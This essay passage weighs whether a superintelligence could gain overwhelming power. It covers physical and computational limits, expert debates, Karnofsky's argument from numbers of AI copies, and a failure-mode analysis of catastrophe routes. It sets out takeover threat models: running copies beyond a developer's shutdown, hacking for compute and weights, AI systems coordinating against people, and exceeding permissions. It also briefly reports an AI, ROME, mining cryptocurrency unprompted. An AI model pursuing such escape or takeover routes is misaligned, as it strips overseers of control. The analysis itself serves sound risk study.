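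Other limits are too distant to matter for a long time. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum for the heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. An Nvidia H100 chip uses up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10^(−13) joules, more than 200 million times the minimum for one bit.

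The comparison overstates how far the chip is from the limit, because multiplying two numbers erases many bits. If one operation erases 3,000 bits, which is a rough guess, the minimum rises to about 9 × 10^(−18) joules, and the chip still uses about 80,000 times as much. Its efficiency could double 16 times before it reached the limit, though engineers may well run into other obstacles first. Landauer's minimum also applies only to erased information. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a design by Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that avoids most erasure, and by their calculation it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation than the computers in *Nanosystems*.

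Ignorance sets a much closer limit on forecasting. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, then:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/2)

Suppose a superintelligence measured the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely than people do. If forecast errors double every two days, its forecasts would stay useful for only about 20 days longer, since 1,000 is about ten doublings. A further thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in the finest details of the weather grow faster than errors in large storms. Reasoning longer about the same measurements would not recover the details they missed.

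A system that can keep correcting its course often doesn't need a long forecast. A pilot cannot predict the next minute's gusts but can still land the plane. The limit on prediction therefore matters most for plans that have to be settled in advance, and less where a superintelligence could watch what happened and adjust.

Limits from computational complexity are usually less severe than they look. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. One example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10^79 possible routes, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe, so checking each one is hopeless.

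Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem that came from chip design, and proved that no shorter one exists. Their program ruled out vast numbers of routes at once. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and real problems usually have structure that a good method can exploit. Most users would also accept a route 1% longer than the best, which is far easier to find. Genewein and colleagues make the same general point, and mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long the worst cases must take to solve.

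Complexity is a more serious obstacle when a problem is designed to be hard in the typical case. Cryptographers choose problems for which a randomly generated key is very hard to find, so a superintelligence could not count on a particular key being easy to find. Like NP-hardness, the limits of logic concern methods that must work in every case. No method can tell for every program whether it will stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do.

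The six limits concern energy, precision and computation in general, so we can't tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. No known law of physics forbids a cure, since a living body takes in energy and can use it for repairs. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, shows little or no sign of ageing in the laboratory. But a human body is far more complicated, and nobody knows how many kinds of damage cause ageing, whether treatments could repair them all, or whether those treatments would cause cancer or other harm.

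These limits constrain how soon people could be sure of a cure for aging. Direct proof that a treatment given at 50 lets people live to 130 would take 80 years. Animal experiments and measurements of cell damage could provide good evidence much earlier, if researchers first established that those measurements predict how long people live.

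## Whether these abilities would add up to overwhelming power

A system could surpass every expert at research, persuasion and hacking and still lack the power to impose its will on the world. Bostrom calls that power a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else large enough for complete world domination. A government, a company or an AI system acting for itself could hold it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds a superintelligence controls it and can use it to overpower everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, the builder loses control and the system itself holds that power. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work but gives nobody such power. President Trump expressed the dominance view at the UN General Assembly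 in September, saying that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as quoted in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026).

### How the abilities depend on one another

Most of the abilities need something that another one supplies.

| Ability | What it needs | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Weights and compute | Labour for everything else |
| Self-improvement | Compute for experiments, and a reliable way to judge changes | Better copies that cost less to run |
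| Acquiring compute | Money, permission or a break-in | Room for copies and experiments |
| Persuasion and forecasting | A network connection and people who listen | Money, allies and access |
| Hacking | A network connection and unfixed flaws | Access, stolen compute and possibly the system's own weights |
| Scientific research | Compute and, in most fields, laboratories | Better methods and products to sell |
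| Building things | Designs, materials, and robots or workers | Chips, power plants and machines |

A shortage of computing power would limit a superintelligence the most. If it could not get more chips, it could add copies of itself only by taking hardware from experiments, and training a better successor would take hardware from both. If it still depended on its developer's data centre, the developer could cut off its computing power and stop its copies and experiments by switching the data centre off. The system would survive this only if it was already running somewhere else.

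Self-improvement would also stall if the system could not tell real gains from apparent ones. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. Automated researchers might therefore improve only the skills they could measure.

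Mathematics, persuasion, forecasting and hacking depend least on the other abilities. Models with fixed weights already do all four well, so these skills would remain even if self-improvement stopped. Building things depends on nearly all the other abilities and, for now, on human workers.

The links also work at different speeds. Within weeks, better code can reduce the computing power each copy needs, but a new chip plant takes years to build.

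### The argument for overwhelming power

The case that a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage has four premises:

1. Some of its abilities would be far above the human level.
2. These abilities would reinforce one another, so a lead in one would become a lead in the others.
3. No rival AI system or human institution would keep pace.
4. The system could act before others responded.

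The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. For example, a system with superhuman abilities that reinforced one another would still lack a decisive advantage if a rival a few weeks behind could undo whatever it did.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They doubt that AI can far exceed people at many real-world tasks. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

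The evidence so far refutes neither prediction. The best AI forecasters have matched teams of professionals but not outperformed them. AI has been more persuasive than champion debaters, but on policy questions, and the only sacrifice researchers measured was a very small charitable donation.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. Superforecasters beat the pundits, and better ways of combining forecasts then beat individual superforecasters. Anyone who declared a ceiling in 1980 would have been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that human ability has always included the use of tools, which now include AI. If people with AI can match AI alone, progress in AI gives more power to the people who have access to it. This answer is weaker for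 tasks where speed matters, because a person who checks each step slows the work down.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that the argument focuses on intelligence when it should focus on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", which depends on much more than intelligence. They describe many steps between a more capable model and any effect on society. Companies have to turn the model into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay. Kapoor makes the same point in a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode, arguing that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power.

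A strong objection to the second premise is that outside obstacles can delay even a very capable system. A system might design a better power grid in an afternoon but still have to wait years for permits. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that a system cannot remove such obstacles by improving itself.

The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The project's argument also requires fast adoption only in AI companies, government and the armed forces. The reply is convincing for AI companies, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. It is less convincing for government and the armed forces, because an official can ask a chatbot for advice without giving it authority over anything.

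A second reply is that an AI system can use some abilities without waiting for people to adopt it. A system that breaks into a computer can use it without permission, and one that persuades a manager can use the manager's authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes what an organisation permits a system to do from what the system can cause. The objection is therefore strongest against a system that stays within its permissions. If a system exceeds them, much depends on how well people guard the things worth controlling.

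Narayanan and Kapoor have become more concerned about self-improvement. In September 2025 they said they had barely discussed it because the bottlenecks lay elsewhere. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a note two months later, he called the human bottleneck in AI research essential for staying in control and warned that fully automated self-improvement could remove that bottleneck. He still expects outside bottlenecks to prevent this from leading to superintelligence.

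*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), their latest statement, announces a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. It maintains that people and organisations set the pace of change more than AI capabilities do, and criticises the idea that a superintelligence would simply overcome such obstacles. But it also treats bottlenecks as problems to work on. Clinical trials slow down new drugs, for example, and the researchers want to find out how to make them faster. Each such reform would bring benefits sooner, but would also remove one of the limits that their case against overwhelming power relies on.

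The dispute is partly about timing. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the claims that self-improvement is imminent, that it will quickly produce superintelligence, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. Someone can accept the first two and still expect radical change to take decades.

### Rival AI systems

Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on whether progress is accelerating. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader has 1.8 times as much as the follower, a gap of about four points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If it grows tenfold a month, the leader has a thousand times as much, a gap of about 45 points. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, released more than a year apart, differed by 16 points.

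According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance view holds that the gap in ability between a leading AI programme and one three months behind could only grow. This is true only while progress keeps accelerating. Once the leader reached a limit, such as a shortage of chips, the follower would catch up three months later. It might do so sooner by stealing the leader's weights or training a model to imitate the leader's. The leader would therefore have limited time to make its advantage permanent, for example by forcing every other AI programme to stop.

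Governments with nuclear weapons would be hard to coerce. Under the dominance doctrine, AI would overcome this obstacle with missile defences, or with cyberattacks that disable an opponent's weapons before it can use them. Either would have to work almost perfectly. If an opponent launched 200 warheads and a defence had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one got through. An opponent that saw itself falling behind would also have reason to sabotage the leader's data centres while it still could. The claim that the first superintelligence would let its owner easily disarm every rival is speculative.

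Karnofsky answers the point about rivals differently in the Cold Takes post where he estimated how many copies a developer could run. He argues that if AI systems in general had goals that conflicted with people's, and coordinated, a balance of power between companies would not help, because the systems on every side would be working together. The total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans would matter instead. This argument assumes that models from competing developers would cooperate. Copies of one model have some reason to do so, but models from different developers would need a way to find common aims and trust one another without anyone noticing. No experiment has tested whether they could do this on anything close to the necessary scale.

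### Speed and dependence on people

Acting before others can respond requires either speed or concealment. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that people in revolutions can turn from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that even if new capabilities arrive faster than institutions can assess them, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may delay release until they have better safeguards.

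A more basic obstacle is that a superintelligence would depend on industry run by people. It would need a constant supply of electricity from power stations that people operate, and it would need replacement chips. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would lose half of them in less than seven years. A system that destroyed or paralysed human society would therefore damage itself unless robots could already do the work. Even an ambitious expansion of robot production would not make nearly enough robots by the end of 2030.

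This dependence on human workers is a strong reason to doubt a sudden attack on humanity in the next few years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a system could gain control of governments or companies and keep people at work, because the power stations would continue to run.

People may also come to depend on the system. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down yet have no acceptable way to provide essential services without it. They describe a gradual route to the permanent loss of human control, in which people hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason. The system would not have to act quickly or in secret, but the loss of control would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way to take those decisions back.

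### Karnofsky's case from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without any superhuman insight. He assumes systems that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and that want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to that end. His argument then has three steps:

1. The hardware that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies.
2. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, until there were billions of them.
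3. A population that rivalled humanity in numbers and resources could develop enough military technology to win.

He compares this to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argues that people would be right to worry about them even though they had no bodies on Earth.

The number of chips in the world allows a rough check of the first two steps. Karnofsky assumes that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second, so an H100 chip working at full efficiency could run about ten copies. The 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could have run 120 to 160 million copies, fewer than he expects from a single developer. OpenAI's share could have run about 17 million. If the world's supply triples every year, then a little over three years after the end of 2025 it could run as many copies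 as there are people of working age. This would happen sooner if software became more efficient, and later if chips ran below full efficiency, as they ordinarily do.

The projection that human-level copies could one day be as numerous as human workers therefore rests on reasonable inputs. But it counts every AI chip in the world, and people own those chips. To use them all, the copies would need the owners' consent or a way to use the chips without it. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find hardware that people could not shut down. Tests of self-copying have not shown this, because none has included defenders trying to stop the copies.

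The larger group also does not always win. In 1901 fewer than 200,000 British people lived in India, yet Britain ruled nearly 300 million Indians, largely through Indian soldiers and officials. A small, well-organised group can rule a much larger one, but usually with a great deal of cooperation from the people it rules. Similarly, a few million AI copies that worked together and had human allies might achieve more than a billion that lacked both coordination and allies.

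Karnofsky's case drops only one of the four premises, superhuman insight. It still requires that the systems build up resources, that rival systems do not stop them, and that people respond too late. Its main strength is that it needs no new science, since people already build weapons and run armies with human-level minds. If hundreds of millions of human-level copies coordinated and could not be switched off, his conclusion would be plausible, but both conditions remain speculative.

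### Which links have evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki examine how AI could lead to human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. They use a failure-mode analysis, tracing each route to disaster and identifying which safeguards would have to fail. Their main rule is that evidence for one step in a route does not count as evidence for the next. The table compares one of their illustrative routes with the evidence available in late 2026.

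| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An AI system acts in a harmful way | ROME mined cryptocurrency without instructions, and agents in a UK government test acted against real organisations |
| The action has serious effects | Tests on networks without defenders, but no comparable real case |
| The effects spread widely | Studies of power grids and other linked systems, with causes other than AI |
| People fail to stop it | No direct test |
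| A catastrophe strikes the whole of civilisation | None |
| Survivors cannot recover, or lose control for good | None |

Sienicki and Sienicki consider the last step the most uncertain. People are widely dispersed, and some could survive the loss of modern institutions, so an AI system able to wreck the world economy would still need another way to kill everyone. Overwhelming power does not require extinction, however, since a system could hold it while everyone stayed alive and even prosperous.

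They also warn that a system does not have to be superintelligent to do great damage. One with narrow abilities could do so if many organisations relied on it or if it controlled something important. This widens the range of possible dangers, but it does not show that present systems could cause a permanent disaster.

### Why multiplying the links misleads

One underlying fact may affect every link in a chain like this, so the links may not be independent. The common method of guessing a probability for each link and multiplying them assumes that they are. Under that assumption, five links with a 50% chance each give a product of about 3%, which suggests that the whole argument is very unlikely to be right.

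Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, AI research turns out to be easy to accelerate, and each of the five links has a 90% chance of holding. In the other it turns out to be hard, and each has a 10% chance. Someone who does not know which is true would give every link a 50% chance. But the chance that all five hold is:

0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.295

That is about 30%, more than nine times the answer from simple multiplication. The correct method is to multiply conditional probabilities, estimating each link's chance given that the earlier links held. In this example, once the first link holds, the chance of the second rises from 50% to 82%.

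Correlation can also lower the combined probability. The advances that made one system extremely capable might spread quickly to its rivals, so that great ability and a lasting lead rarely occurred together. If each had a 50% chance but the two never occurred together, the probability of both would be zero, whereas multiplying the chances would give 25%.

The result also depends on the number of links. Ten links at 80% each give 11%, while five give 33%, so an analyst can lower the result by splitting the same scenario into more steps. Sienicki and Sienicki object that multiplication treats every factor as essential. A system with no direct access to the outside world scores zero on access, which makes the product zero, yet it could still have a large effect if people acted on what it wrote. A calculation for one route also leaves out all the others.

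Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no proper basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project answers that estimates of the risk of nuclear war have the same problem, yet people still take that risk seriously. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The project adds that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger were zero.

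Sienicki and Sienicki give no overall probability. They propose measuring narrower ones, such as the chance that people notice a specified dangerous behaviour in time to respond, and the chance that they then stop it. Researchers could estimate both for existing systems, though the results might not apply to a much more capable one.
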